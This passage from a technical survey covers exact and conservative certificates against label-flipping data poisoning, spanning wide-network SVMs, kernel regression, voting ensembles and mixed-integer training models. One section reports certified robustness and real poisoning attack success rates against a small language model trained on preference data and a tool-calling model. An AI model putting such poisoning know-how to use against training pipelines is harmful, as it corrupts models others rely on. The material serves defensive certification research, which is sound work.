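No weight exceeds C, so the first term is at most $C\sum_j|Q_{ij}|$, which the condition limits to 1. The slope is therefore never positive. Since the SVM minimises the objective, raising a weight never makes the solution worse, so setting every weight to C is optimal. The labels affect only the signs of the terms, and the bound uses absolute values, so it holds for any labels. If a row sum equals exactly 1/C, other weights may also be optimal, but they give the same score.

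In the earlier example with two training points, each row sums to 1.5, so the theorem applies for C up to 2/3. That is why a flip left the weights unchanged at C = 0.5 but not at C = 1.

Under the theorem's condition, none of LabelCert's big-M constants $M_{u_i}$ is positive, so no training example can ever get past the margin. The hinge loss stops pushing an example only once its margin reaches 1, so here it pushes every example throughout training. If the network's output starts at zero, the training equation then has the solution

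$$f_\tau(x)=(1-e^{-\tau})\,C\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,Q(x,x_i),$$

where τ is the training time. Training only scales the scores up, and the predicted class is the same from the first moment to the last. The constant C also affects only the size of the scores, so the final prediction is

$$\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,Q_{ti}\Big).$$

A version of this result is older than ScaLabelCert. In *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) studied random labelling errors and proposed the "unhinged" loss, which is the hinge loss without its floor at zero. They proved that a sufficiently regularised SVM has the same solution as one trained on the unhinged loss. In the notation used here, their condition is that C is at most $1/(n\max_iQ_{ii})$. This is stricter than the theorem's condition, because no similarity can be larger in absolute value than the largest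 self-similarity, but it takes much less computation to check. For CIFAR-10, it requires 50,000 self-similarities, while the row sums require about 1.25 billion kernel entries.

Van Rooyen and colleagues also showed why such a model tolerates random errors. If each label is flipped independently with probability ρ, the expected score is the clean score multiplied by $1-2\rho$, so its sign doesn't change when ρ is below one half. This tolerance does not extend to an attacker, who can choose the labels that matter most for one test point.

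### Finding the smallest attack by sorting

Each training example contributes $a_i=\operatorname{sign}(\hat p_t)\,y_i\,Q_{ti}$ to the prediction for test point $t$, which supports the predicted class if positive and opposes it if negative. The contributions sum to $S=|\hat p_t|/C$, the absolute value of the clean score divided by $C$, so $S$ is positive. Flipping label $i$ changes $a_i$ to $-a_i$, which lowers the sum by $2a_i$. A set of flips therefore changes the prediction when the original contributions of the flipped examples add up to more than $S/2$.

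ScaLabelCert sorts the contributions from largest to smallest and adds them up until the total exceeds $S/2$. The number of contributions added is the smallest number of flips that changes the prediction, and the certified radius is one less.

Suppose the contributions are 5, 4, 3, 1 and −1. They sum to 12, so an attacker must flip labels whose contributions total more than 6 to make the sum negative. Flipping the label with the largest contribution leaves a sum of 2, and flipping the two largest leaves −6. The attacker needs two flips, so the certified radius is 1.

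The rule is optimal because no set of $k$ labels can contribute more in total than the $k$ labels with the largest contributions. If this maximum total is less than $S/2$ for every $k$ below $k'$, no attack with fewer than $k'$ flips can succeed.

Sorting time grows as $n\log n$. For 50,000 labels in two classes, one sort takes roughly 800,000 comparisons, while LabelCert's program would have 150,000 binary variables. The sort also gives the radius without a separate run for each budget. The labels it selects form a successful attack, which a reviewer can check by adding up the new contributions.

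LabelCert and ScaLabelCert treat ties differently. If three training labels contribute 3, 2 and 1 to the score, flipping the label that contributes 3 makes the score zero. LabelCert counts this as a successful attack and gives a radius of 0. ScaLabelCert requires the score to change sign, so the attack needs a second flip and the radius is 1. A user comparing the two methods should first apply the same tie rule to both.

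### More than two classes

For several classes, ScaLabelCert uses the one-vs-all method, like LabelCert. With equal weights, the predicted class is the one whose training examples have the largest total similarity to the test point. Call it $c^*$, and let $d$ be its lead over a rival class $c'$. The most that one flip can reduce this lead depends on the example's current label and on its similarity to the test point:

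| Current label | Similarity $Q_{ti}$ | Best new label | Reduction in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c^*$ | positive | $c'$ | $2Q_{ti}$ |
| $c'$ | negative | $c^*$ | $2\lvert Q_{ti}\rvert$ |
| another class | positive | $c'$ | $Q_{ti}$ |
| another class | negative | $c^*$ | $\lvert Q_{ti}\rvert$ |

In the remaining cases, a flip can't reduce the lead. ScaLabelCert sorts the reductions and counts how many it takes to exceed $d$. It repeats this for each rival and takes the smallest count. The certified radius is again one less than this count, and the total running time grows as $Kn\log n$ for $K$ classes.

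This calculation only requires the rival to overtake $c^*$, so a third class might end up ahead of both. The attack would then not produce the class it was computed for, but the minimum over all rivals is still correct. The smallest attack that puts some rival ahead of $c^*$ changes the prediction, because $c^*$ is no longer the top class. No smaller attack can change it, because any attack that changes the prediction must put some class ahead of $c^*$.

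The earlier example with ten training points satisfies the condition for equal weights. The total similarities are 1.5 for class A (five examples at 0.3), 0.8 for class B (four at 0.2) and 0.5 for class C (a single example). B trails A by 0.7. Relabelling an A example as B narrows this gap by 0.6, and relabelling the C example as B narrows it by 0.5, so B needs two flips. C trails A by 1.0 and can close at most 0.6 of that per flip, so it also needs two. The certified radius is therefore 1. LabelCert's relaxed certificate could not certify this prediction against even one flip.

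The argument gives the smallest number of training labels an attacker must change to switch the prediction to some other class. Forcing one particular class can take more changes, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues compute only upper and lower bounds on that number, which they use to certify ensembles.

### Kernel regression

Networks trained on the regularised squared loss need no condition like the one on C, because the weights in their score, $w=(Q+\lambda I)^{-1}Q_t$, do not depend on the labels. ScaLabelCert replaces each similarity $Q_{ti}$ with $w_i$ and sorts as before, whether there are two classes or more. The certificate is exact for every λ, so a user can choose λ for accuracy, robustness or a compromise between them.

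The choice of λ has a large effect on the certified radius. Suppose ten training points are all labelled +1, each has a self-similarity of 1 and a similarity of 0.8 to the others, and the test point is identical to the first of them. The table gives the radius for three values of λ.

| λ | Weight of the identical point | Weight of each other point | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
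| 1 | 0.239 | 0.072 | 3 |
| very large | 1/λ | 0.8/λ | 4 |

Without regularisation, flipping the label of the identical training point is enough to change the prediction. As regularisation increases, the other nine points also affect it, and at very large λ the model classifies the same way as an SVM with a small C.

The disadvantage is that kernel regression has to invert the full kernel matrix of the training set, which an SVM with a small C doesn't need. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, explain that the time for inversion grows with the cube of the number of examples and the memory with its square. They put the limit for a standard processor at around 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set. Computing the matrix entries can also take a long time, and took around 300 GPU-hours for one convolutional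 network's kernel on CIFAR-10.

Adlam and colleagues reached five million examples by spreading the work over many machines and solving the equations iteratively. The matrix alone took up about 100 terabytes. Certification would take more work than their predictions did. Kernel regression makes predictions by solving the equations once for each class and reusing the solution for every test point. The certificate needs the weight of every training label for every test point, so it requires a separate solution for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. An iterative solver also stops when its answer is close enough, so the certificate is exact only if the remaining error is too small to change the number of flips.

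The network that Mohgaonkar and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 does not need the large inversion, because its kernel is linear. The kernel can be written as $Q=ZZ^\top$, where $Z$ has a row $z_i$ for each training image and one more column than there are features. A standard identity then gives

$$(ZZ^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}Zz_t=Z\,(Z^\top Z+\lambda I)^{-1}z_t .$$

The matrix inverted on the right-hand side has one row per column of $Z$. With 512 features, for instance, it would be 513 by 513 instead of 50,000 by 50,000. An exact kernel-regression certificate for all of CIFAR-10 with this network should therefore be feasible on an ordinary computer, although they report none.

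Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, also fits this scheme. Adlam and colleagues used it to expand CIFAR-10 twentyfold and reached a test accuracy of 91.2%, a record for a pure kernel method. All copies of an image share its label, so one flip affects all twenty. A certifier would add up the contributions of each image's copies and sort the 50,000 totals. Nobody seems to have certified such a kernel against label flips. Doing so would give an exact certificate for an accurate image classifier without pretrained features, but the radius might be small, because lightly regularised kernel regression gives individual labels a lot of influence.

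### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified single networks on MNIST, MNIST 1-vs-7 (only the handwritten ones and sevens) and CIFAR-10. For both versions of MNIST, they fed RotNet features into an infinitely wide network with one convolutional layer and no pooling. For CIFAR-10, they used the linear network on SimCLR features.

On CIFAR-10, the network trained on the hinge loss still had "non-trivial" certified accuracy at 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the training labels. An earlier conservative certificate for a voting ensemble could not certify any test image beyond 500 flips. The largest training set in the LabelCert experiments had 120 labels, so ScaLabelCert handled over 400 times as many.

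Flipping 2% of CIFAR-10's training labels, or 1,000 labels, can change a fifth of the labels in one class, because each class has 5,000 training images. Let $W$ be the total similarity of the predicted class's training images to the test image, and $R$ the total for the runner-up. Relabelling an average image of the predicted class as the runner-up reduces the lead by $2W/5000$. An attacker who picks the best 1,000 images therefore reduces it by at least $0.4W$, so a prediction can withstand 1,000 flips only if $R$ is at most 60% of $W$.

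The same calculation limits how robust this type of model can be. If $R$ is not negative, 2,500 flips are enough to eliminate the lead, because they can relabel half of the predicted class. Therefore, no prediction can be robust to flipping more than about 5% of CIFAR-10's labels, however good the features are. The limit would be a smaller share of the data for datasets with more classes, because each class makes up less of the training set.

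On MNIST 1-vs-7, a single kernel-regression model had a certified accuracy close to 80% at a budget where the best ensemble of such models had a certified accuracy of zero. Single SVMs also had higher certified accuracy than ensembles of SVMs on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### What a small C costs in accuracy

A small C forces the SVM to give every training example the same weight. An ordinary SVM can give no weight to examples that are easy to classify and rely on those near the boundary between classes, which often makes it more accurate.

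Mohgaonkar and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10. They drew class-balanced training subsets of several sizes, five per size, trained the wide network on them with different values of C, and evaluated it on the full test set. Accuracy was constant below the threshold because, by the theorem, all these values of C produce the same classifier. They conclude that performance remains competitive there, but they show the comparison only as curves and do not state how much accuracy is lost.

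The experiment was not repeated on MNIST because the threshold was much higher there, on the order of 100. This is a weak reason, since the effect of C depends on the scale of the kernel, and a threshold of 100 shows only that the similarities are small. Measuring the loss in accuracy requires comparing the classifier below the threshold with the best one above it.

Van Rooyen and colleagues compared linear classifiers trained on the hinge loss, with almost no regularisation, with ones trained on the unhinged loss, which is equivalent to a small C. With clean labels, the two had the same error, to the nearest percentage point, on three of four small standard datasets. On the fourth, the error was 5% with the hinge loss and 19% with the unhinged loss. When 20% of the labels were randomly flipped, the hinge loss did slightly worse on this dataset too, with an error of 21% against 19%. Equal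 weights can therefore reduce accuracy on clean data by a lot or not at all, and a user should measure the effect for their own features and dataset.

The squared loss may avoid this problem, since its certificate is exact for every λ. If a small C lowers accuracy too much, a developer could switch to kernel regression and tune λ, provided the kernel matrix is manageable.

### Where the speed comes from

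ScaLabelCert is fast because it certifies simpler models. In both kinds of network, the score is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend only on the features. Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that these classifiers can be interpreted as weighted nearest-neighbour models, in which every training example votes for its own label. The earlier vote among nine neighbours is the special case in which nine contributions all equal 1.

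The CIFAR-10 network is even simpler. Because its kernel is linear and the classes are equally large, it averages the features of each class's training images and predicts the class whose average has the largest inner product with the test image's features. Van Rooyen and colleagues describe the general form of this model as a nearest-centroid classifier. It is a neural network in the sense that an infinitely wide network with one linear hidden layer converges to it. Most of its ability to recognise images comes from the SimCLR features. The certificate treats these features as fixed, so it gives no protection if an attacker has tampered with them.

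The kernel can be much more complex than this, because the sort works for any similarity that doesn't depend on the labels, including the NTK of a deep convolutional network. The sort can't cover training that gives some labelled examples more weight because of the other labels, as an SVM with a larger C does.

### Larger C and whole test sets

An SVM with a C above the threshold generally still needs LabelCert's integer program, but the row sums are worth checking first. Sabanayagam and colleagues used C = 0.0001 for six-class Citeseer with 120 labels. If the absolute similarities in every row average no more than about 83, the theorem applies, and sorting gives the same exact certificates that took the solver 1 to 30 minutes per node.

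The theorem is also useful when only some rows satisfy its condition. The slope argument applies to each training example separately, so an example whose row sum is at most 1/C has weight C under every labelling. A certifier can fix that weight in LabelCert's program and remove the two binary variables that describe it. If $v$ of the $m$ training examples violate the condition, the program has $m+2v$ binary variables instead of $3m$.

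A limited flip budget also allows a larger C, because the theorem covers all labellings and the attacker can reach only a few of them. Suppose there are 100 training examples in two equal classes, with a self-similarity of 1, a similarity of 0.5 within a class and 0.3 between classes. Each row sums to 40.5, so the theorem requires C to be at most 0.025. With equal weights and clean labels, however, similarities to the other class are subtracted from an example's margin, which is only 10.5C. Five flips can raise it to at most 13.5C, so if C is at most 0.074, all the weights stay equal for every attack of up to five flips and the sort is exact up to that budget. This extends the certificate to more training settings but doesn't improve accuracy, because equal weights always give the same classifier.

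For an SVM with a C well above these limits, no known exact method runs in polynomial time. The research poster *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) lists relaxing exactness for faster certification as future work.

ScaLabelCert certifies one prediction at a time. Certifying a whole test set against a single set of flips is NP-hard, even when all the weights are equal. This follows by reduction from the hitting set problem, an NP-hard problem that asks whether some $r$ elements include at least one member of every set in a given collection. Each element becomes a training example labelled +1, and each set becomes a test point with a similarity of 1 to its members and 0 to the other elements. One more training example, also labelled +1, has a negative similarity to each test point that brings the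 point's clean score down to 1. The training examples have no similarity to each other, so a C of 1 or less gives them equal weights if their self-similarities are 1. Flipping any member of a set lowers its test point's score from 1 to −1, and flipping the added example never helps the attacker. An attack with $r$ flips can therefore change every prediction exactly when some $r$ elements include a member of every set.

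An exact collective certificate still requires solving an integer program, though a smaller one than LabelCert's. With equal weights, the training conditions disappear, and for two classes the program has one binary variable per label and one per test point. Even this program could be too large to solve for CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels. Counting the individually robust predictions gives a conservative collective certificate with no extra computation.

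## Certificates for ensembles, from counting votes to counting flips

Two groups certified the image dataset CIFAR-10 against label flips in 2020, several years before ScaLabelCert. Both replaced the single network with a vote among many models, because a few flips can change only a limited part of the vote. Both certificates are conservative, and they apply only to the ensemble, not to a single network trained on all the labels.

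### Adding noise to the labels

Randomized smoothing began as a defence against test-time attacks. It classifies many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common class. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, add the noise to the training labels instead. Their smoothed classifier returns the class that a model is most likely to predict after each training label is flipped with probability $q$ and the model is trained on the result.

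An attacker who flips $r$ labels shifts the distribution of noisy labellings, but the shifted distribution still overlaps with the original one. With two classes, if the winning class has a share $p$ of the vote, the prediction cannot change as long as

$$r\;\le\;\frac{\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\ln\big(q/(1-q)\big)} .$$

Certifying a large radius requires an extremely lopsided vote. With $q=0.1$, the winning label must receive 99.3% of the vote to certify a single flip, and the losing share must shrink by a factor of about 34 for each additional flip. For 100 flips, the losing share must be below $10^{-153}$, which is too small to establish with any feasible number of training runs.

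Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore gave up sampling and used linear classifiers fitted by least squares on fixed features. The score is then a sum of the labels with fixed weights, as in kernel regression. A Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for sums of independent random variables, gives a formula that limits the losing share, so the guarantee holds with certainty. But the formula for $r$ is not tight. A combinatorial calculation that needs more computation certified about twice as many flips from the same vote.

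Rosenfeld and colleagues reached 50% certified accuracy at 175 flips on CIFAR-10, using SimCLR features. On 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, certified accuracy was 81.3% at 23 flips, enough for an attacker to change more than 99% of an undefended network's predictions.

The method has lost most of its advantage since then. Its least-squares classifier is kernel regression with a linear kernel, so ScaLabelCert's sort now gives the exact radius of the classifier without noise. Smoothing would still be worthwhile if the noise increased robustness by more than the slack in the bound, but whether it does is an open question.

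### One flip, one vote

Partition aggregation limits the attacker more directly by giving each label to only one member of the ensemble. Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed two versions in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. The general version, DPA, is for attackers who insert or delete whole examples, and semi-supervised DPA (SS-DPA) is for attackers who flip labels.

SS-DPA first sorts the training examples by their features and deals them out into $k$ equal parts. The sorting does not use labels, so an attacker who flips labels cannot move an example to another part. One feature extractor, such as SimCLR, learns from all the examples without their labels. Each member of the ensemble is a classifier trained on the extracted features and labels of its own part. The members then vote, and ties go to the class with the lower number.

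If class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes, SS-DPA certifies

$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbf 1[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

flips, where $\mathbf 1[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival $c'$ would win a tie and 0 otherwise. One flip can alter at most one member, and the worst it can do is move that member's vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. The formula assumes that a single flip is always enough to do this. It uses only the votes, so it is a black-box certificate and works for any kind of classifier.

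Training must be deterministic, because a member that could vote differently when retrained on the same labels might change its vote even if the attacker never touched its part. Levine and Feizi sort each part before training and fix every member's random seed. They call their certificates "exact" because the certificates involve no sampling error, but they are conservative by the definition used here.

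The table gives their results for CIFAR-10. The median is the number of flips at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Members | Labels per member | Member accuracy | Ensemble accuracy | Median certified flips | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 | 25 |
| 250 | 200 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 | 500 |

The formula can certify at most $k/2$ flips, and with 50 or 250 members the median is at or just below that ceiling. These two medians therefore reflect the number of members and give almost no information about how many flips it would take to change a vote. Within SS-DPA, a larger certificate requires more members, which leaves each with fewer labels and lowers its accuracy.

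In one experiment, the pessimistic assumption was true. Levine and Feizi trained 13,007 members to separate handwritten ones from sevens, giving each member a single label. They first grouped the images into two clusters without using the labels. A member gives a test image its own label if the image falls in the same cluster as its training example, and the opposite label otherwise. One flip always reverses such a member, so the formula gives the true radius. Accuracy was 95.5%, and every prediction withstands 5,952 flips, or 45.8% of the labels. This works because the two digits form separate clusters before anyone labels them, so the labels only have to determine which cluster is "one" and which is "seven", and reversing that requires flipping nearly half of them.

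### Later voting schemes

Research after 2020 mostly changed how the ensemble's members train or vote. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) puts each example into several overlapping training sets instead of one. Against general poisoning, this raised the share of certified predictions by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on a set of German traffic signs.

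In *Run-Off Election*, Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023) added a second round, in which every member votes for one of the two leading classes. Members that voted for a losing class in the first round can therefore still affect the result. The certificate has to cover more kinds of attack, because an attacker can now win the run-off, knock the leading class out in the first round, or bring a third class into the run-off. The gains can still be large. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) trained 20 copies of a small language model, Gemma2-2B, on separate parts of a preference dataset. With nine altered training examples, plain voting guaranteed the first word or word fragment of 9.6% of the answers, and run-off voting guaranteed 42.4%.

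Ghitu and Wicker also certified a model that chooses which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 training examples among 500 members and asked how many examples an attacker must alter to produce a different valid call. The median was 249, just below the maximum of 250, and the smaller CIFAR-10 ensembles also came close to their maximums. The model chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without training. Running all 500 members one after another on a single graphics card took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

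Ghitu and Wicker's tests with a real attack suggest that such certificates greatly understate an ensemble's robustness. A certificate for an ensemble of 20 models can cover at most about ten altered examples. When they altered 10% of the preference data, the attack succeeded in 5.7% of attempts in the ensemble's worst case, compared with 48.9% against a single model.

Partitioning a graph can leave each ensemble member with too few labels. Gosch and colleagues calculate that 281 members would get about four labels each on Cora-ML, which has seven classes, even with 40% of the nodes labelled. With 80 members, accuracy was already down to about 40%, against 78.8% for a single GCN. They therefore have each member label more nodes itself, first by spreading its few labels along the graph's links and then by adding its own most confident predictions. These extra labels all derive from the member's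 own part, so one flip still affects only one vote. Accuracy recovered to around 80%. The method depends on linked nodes usually belonging to the same class, and its certificate still uses the vote formula, so 80 members can certify at most 40 flips.

### Pricing each vote in flips

Mohgaonkar and colleagues kept the partitions of SS-DPA and dropped the assumption that one flip changes a vote. Their method, EnsembleCert, first finds $\rho_i^c$, the smallest number of flips in part $i$ that makes member $i$ vote for class $c$. For very wide networks, ScaLabelCert computes these numbers by sorting. EnsembleCert then looks for the set of vote changes that overturns the majority with the fewest flips. The parts share no labels, so the total number of flips in an attack is the sum of the flips in each part.

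Suppose there are two classes and five members, who vote four to one for the class that wins ties. SS-DPA certifies $\lfloor(4-1)/2\rfloor=1$ flip. If the four majority members need 7, 5, 3 and 2 flips to change their votes, an attacker must change two of these votes, which takes at least 3 + 2 = 5 flips, so EnsembleCert certifies 4.

With two classes, the attacker switches the members that need the fewest flips. A third class makes the choice harder. Suppose nine members vote, five for A and four for B, and A wins ties. Switching any A member to B takes 7 flips. Switching an A member to C takes 2 flips for one member, 3 for another and 4 for each of the rest. The attacker can make B win by moving one vote from A to B, which takes 7 flips, or by moving two votes from A to C, which takes only 5 and leaves B with four votes, A with three and C with two. The certified radius is therefore 4.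 A method that considered only switches from A to B would wrongly certify 6, while SS-DPA would certify 0.

EnsembleCert covers all these cases by treating the attack as a multiple-choice knapsack problem, in which one must pick exactly one option from each of several groups. Each member is a group. To put a rival $c'$ ahead of the winner $c^*$, the attacker has these useful options:

| Member's current vote | Option | Cost in flips | Reduction in the lead |
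|---|---|---|---|
| any class | leave it | 0 | 0 |
| $c^*$ | switch to $c'$ | $\rho_i^{c'}$ | 2 |
| $c^*$ | switch to the cheapest class | $\min_{c\neq c^*}\rho_i^{c}$ | 1, or 2 if that class is $c'$ |
| another class | switch to $c'$ | $\rho_i^{c'}$ | 1 |

Let $v_i^c$ be 1 if member $i$ ends up voting for $c$ and 0 otherwise, let $g_i^c$ be the resulting reduction, and let $d$ be the winner's lead over $c'$. The attacker solves

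$$\min_v\sum_{i,c}\rho_i^c\,v_i^c\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i,c}g_i^c\,v_i^c\ge d+\mathbf 1[c^*<c'],\qquad \sum_c v_i^c=1\ \text{for every } i .$$

EnsembleCert repeats this for each rival, takes the smallest number of flips and subtracts one. As in the multi-class version of ScaLabelCert, requiring the rival to overtake $c^*$ is enough.

Knapsack problems are NP-hard in general, but this one is easy because the reductions are only 0, 1 or 2. The lead is at most the number of members, $N$, so a program can keep a short table of the cheapest known cost for every possible reduction and update it one member at a time. For the five-member example, the table develops like this:

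| Majority members considered so far | Cheapest way to turn one | Cheapest way to turn two |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | not possible |
| 7, 5 | 5 | 12 |
| 7, 5, 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 7, 5, 3, 2 | 2 | 5 |

Each new entry is the smaller of the value above it and the number of flips needed if the new member is turned as well. The 8 in the third row, for instance, is the smaller of 12 and 5 + 3. With at most three options per member and about $N$ columns, the computation grows as $N^2$ for one rival and as $KN^2$ for $K$ classes.

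### Where exactness is lost

With two classes, ScaLabelCert computes the exact number of label flips needed to change each member's vote, so EnsembleCert gives the ensemble's true radius. With more classes, EnsembleCert generally needs the number of flips that would make a member vote for one particular class. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe this number as NP-hard to compute, so they bound it from above and below.

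The lower bound is ScaLabelCert's count for that class, which ignores any third class that might come out ahead. The upper bound comes from an actual attack, which repeatedly flips the label that narrows the gap most and recomputes the scores after every flip until the desired class wins. Running the knapsack on the lower bounds gives a sound certificate for the ensemble, and running it on the upper bounds gives an upper limit on the true radius. Where the two results agree, the certificate is exact.

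The results largely agreed in every plot of medians that Mohgaonkar and colleagues show for wide networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. One reason may be that the lower bound is exact for the class that takes the fewest label flips to reach, which is often the one an attacker wants. A user can check whether the results agree for each test image, and report that prediction's certificate as exact if they do and conservative if they don't.

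EnsembleCert can also use other certificates for its members. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tried it with Rosenfeld and colleagues' smoothed linear classifiers and, for a few partitions, with finite linear networks certified by bounds on gradient training. Some certificates give only a number of flips that cannot change a member's vote. EnsembleCert can then assume that one more flip could switch the vote to any other class, which is sound but conservative. Changing a vote always takes at least one flip, so the result is never worse than SS-DPA's for the same members.

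### What the flip counts changed

With strongly regularised kernel regression, small ensembles had larger certified radii than large ones. On CIFAR-10 with λ = 100, the median certified radius was 219 flips with 10 members and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST with λ = 0.1, it was 356 with 12 members and 82 with 1,200. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 result as 26.5% more flips with a hundredth of the partitions, and argue that it challenges the belief that strong certificates need many partitions.

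The comparison holds for one type of member at one setting. Levine and Feizi reported a median of 392 flips for SS-DPA on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 members, well above 219, although both groups used the same pretrained SimCLR features. Levine and Feizi's measure was stricter, because they took the median over all test images, while Mohgaonkar and colleagues used only the correctly classified ones. On MNIST with 1,200 members, SS-DPA certified a median of 485 flips and EnsembleCert 82. For the same votes, EnsembleCert certifies at least as many flips as the vote formula, so this gap must come from the members. The kernel-regression members evidently agreed with each other much less often than Levine and Feizi's classifiers did.

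Part of the reason may be that λ stayed the same while the parts shrank. A value that suits 5,000 labels can be far too strong for 50. A developer would choose λ separately for each ensemble size, and it is unclear how ensembles of 10 and 1,000 members would then compare.

Weak regularisation reversed the trend. On CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.01, the median rose almost in proportion to the number of members, and the direction changed somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 5. With little regularisation, flipping a few labels can change a member's vote even when its part of the training data is large, so SS-DPA's assumption is nearly correct and counting flips adds little.

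For SVMs with a small C, the median on CIFAR-10 hardly depended on the number of members until it reached SS-DPA's value. A rough calculation suggests that this is because two effects cancel. Doubling the number of members doubles how many the attacker must change, but it also halves the labels in each part and so roughly halves the flips needed per member. This holds until a single flip is enough to change a member's vote, after which both certificates are the same.

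Certification took about 5 seconds per CIFAR-10 test image with 50 members and just under 2 minutes with 500. On MNIST, it took from 8 seconds to about 4 minutes. These times are averages over batches of 100 images on ordinary processors and exclude the time to compute the kernel. At those rates, all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 14 hours with 50 members and two weeks with 500. The knapsack takes most of the time in large ensembles, but with 500 members and ten classes it needs only about 7 million elementary steps per image. Compiled code should run those steps in well under a second, so a better implementation could probably be much faster.

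### Whether to partition at all

Because single wide networks did better than ensembles in the experiments described earlier, Mohgaonkar and colleagues ask in their poster whether partitioning limits robustness. They conclude that on CIFAR-10 the stand-alone classifier is more robust than ensembles of 10, 100 and 1,000 members built from the same base model. They show the single model's result as a curve, so it is hard to compare with SS-DPA's median of 392.

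Partitioning can weaken a robust model because the attacker needs to win only a bare majority of the parts. Suppose 100 training labels all support the predicted class with equal weight. Against a single model, the attacker must flip 51 of them. Against five models trained on 20 labels each, the attacker needs 11 flips to change one model's prediction and must change three models to win the vote, so 33 flips are enough. With many labels and many parts, the attacker needs about half the labels in half the parts, or a quarter of all labels instead of half. This would explain the pattern for SVMs on MNIST, where the median fell sharply with the first few partitions and then levelled off.

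For a fragile model, partitioning instead increases robustness. In the earlier example of kernel regression without regularisation, flipping one label was enough to change the prediction when the test point was identical to a training point. In an ensemble, only one member is trained on that label, and the others outvote that member.

Partitioning is also the practical choice when no exact certificate covers the model. The vote formula applies to any deterministic training procedure, including ordinary finite networks, and DPA extends it to attackers who insert data. Gosch and colleagues object that the exact methods hold only for infinitely wide networks and that scaling them up lowers clean accuracy. Partitioning also reduces accuracy, by about two percentage points between 50 and 1,000 members on CIFAR-10 and by nearly 40 points for the plain graph ensemble.

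For small parts, a developer could also find the flip counts of finite networks by trying every labelling. Each of the 1,000 CIFAR-10 members has 50 labels with nine alternatives each, so testing all 450 single flips for every member would take 450,000 training runs. At the 20 seconds per run that Levine and Feizi report, this would take about 100 days on one graphics card, or about a day on a hundred, and the same runs would cover every test image. If a member's vote survives all 450 flips, changing it takes at least two flips, and EnsembleCert could use that number directly. For the graph ensemble, with 80 members and about ten labels each, the same check would take about 4,800 runs. None of these groups reports trying it.

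## Certifying the actual training run of a finite network

LabelCert and ScaLabelCert replace training with a formula that is exact only for an infinitely wide network. The alternative is to describe training itself. Gradient descent on a finite network is a long but finite series of additions, multiplications and comparisons, so for a given random seed the labels determine the final parameters. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues wrote all these operations as constraints in one optimisation program, together with the attacker's choice of labels and the test of the trained model. A solver then searches for the labels that make the model do worst on that test.

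### From labels to test errors in one program

The program has two classes, coded as 0 and 1. For each training example, a binary variable $s_i$ is 1 if the attacker may change the label $y_i$:

$$y_i(1-s_i)\le\tilde y_i\le y_i(1-s_i)+s_i,\qquad \sum_i s_i\le r,\qquad \tilde y_i,s_i\in\{0,1\}.$$

If $s_i=0$, both limits equal $y_i$ and the label stays as it was. If $s_i=1$, the label can be 0 or 1.

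The rest of the program follows the run step by step. In the forward pass, each layer turns its inputs $z_{k-1}$ into $u_k=W_kz_{k-1}+b_k$, and each ReLU unit outputs $z=\max(0,u)$. A binary variable $a$ is 1 if the unit is active:

$$u\le z\le u-L(1-a),\qquad 0\le z\le U a .$$

The constraints force $z=u$ when $a=1$ and $z=0$ when $a=0$. $L$ and $U$ are bounds on $u$ that must hold under every allowed attack. They play the same role as LabelCert's big-M constants, and bounds that are too narrow can again produce false certificates.

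The program encodes the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-(2\tilde y_i-1)f(x_i))$, in the same way, with a binary variable $h$ that is 1 if the example is short of the margin. The slope of the loss with respect to the score is then $-(2\tilde y_i-1)h$, which is −1, 0 or 1. Writing $g_v$ for the slope of the loss with respect to any quantity $v$, the backward pass applies the chain rule:

$$g_{u_k}=g_{z_k}\odot a_k,\qquad g_{z_{k-1}}=W_k^{\top}g_{u_k},\qquad g_{W_k}=g_{u_k}z_{k-1}^{\top}.$$

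Each step ends with the update $\theta^{(t)}=\theta^{(t-1)}-\frac{\alpha}{B}\sum_i g^{(t,i)}_\theta$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $B$ is the batch size. Every step has its own copy of all the parameters.

After the last training step, the program passes each test point through the final network. A binary variable records the predicted class, and the solver maximises the number of errors. The certificate is collective because all test points share one labelling of the training data. It differs slightly from LabelCert's, which maximises the number of changed predictions, because here a changed prediction that corrects an existing mistake lowers the error count. With a single test point that the clean model classifies correctly, the program gives a sample-wise certificate.

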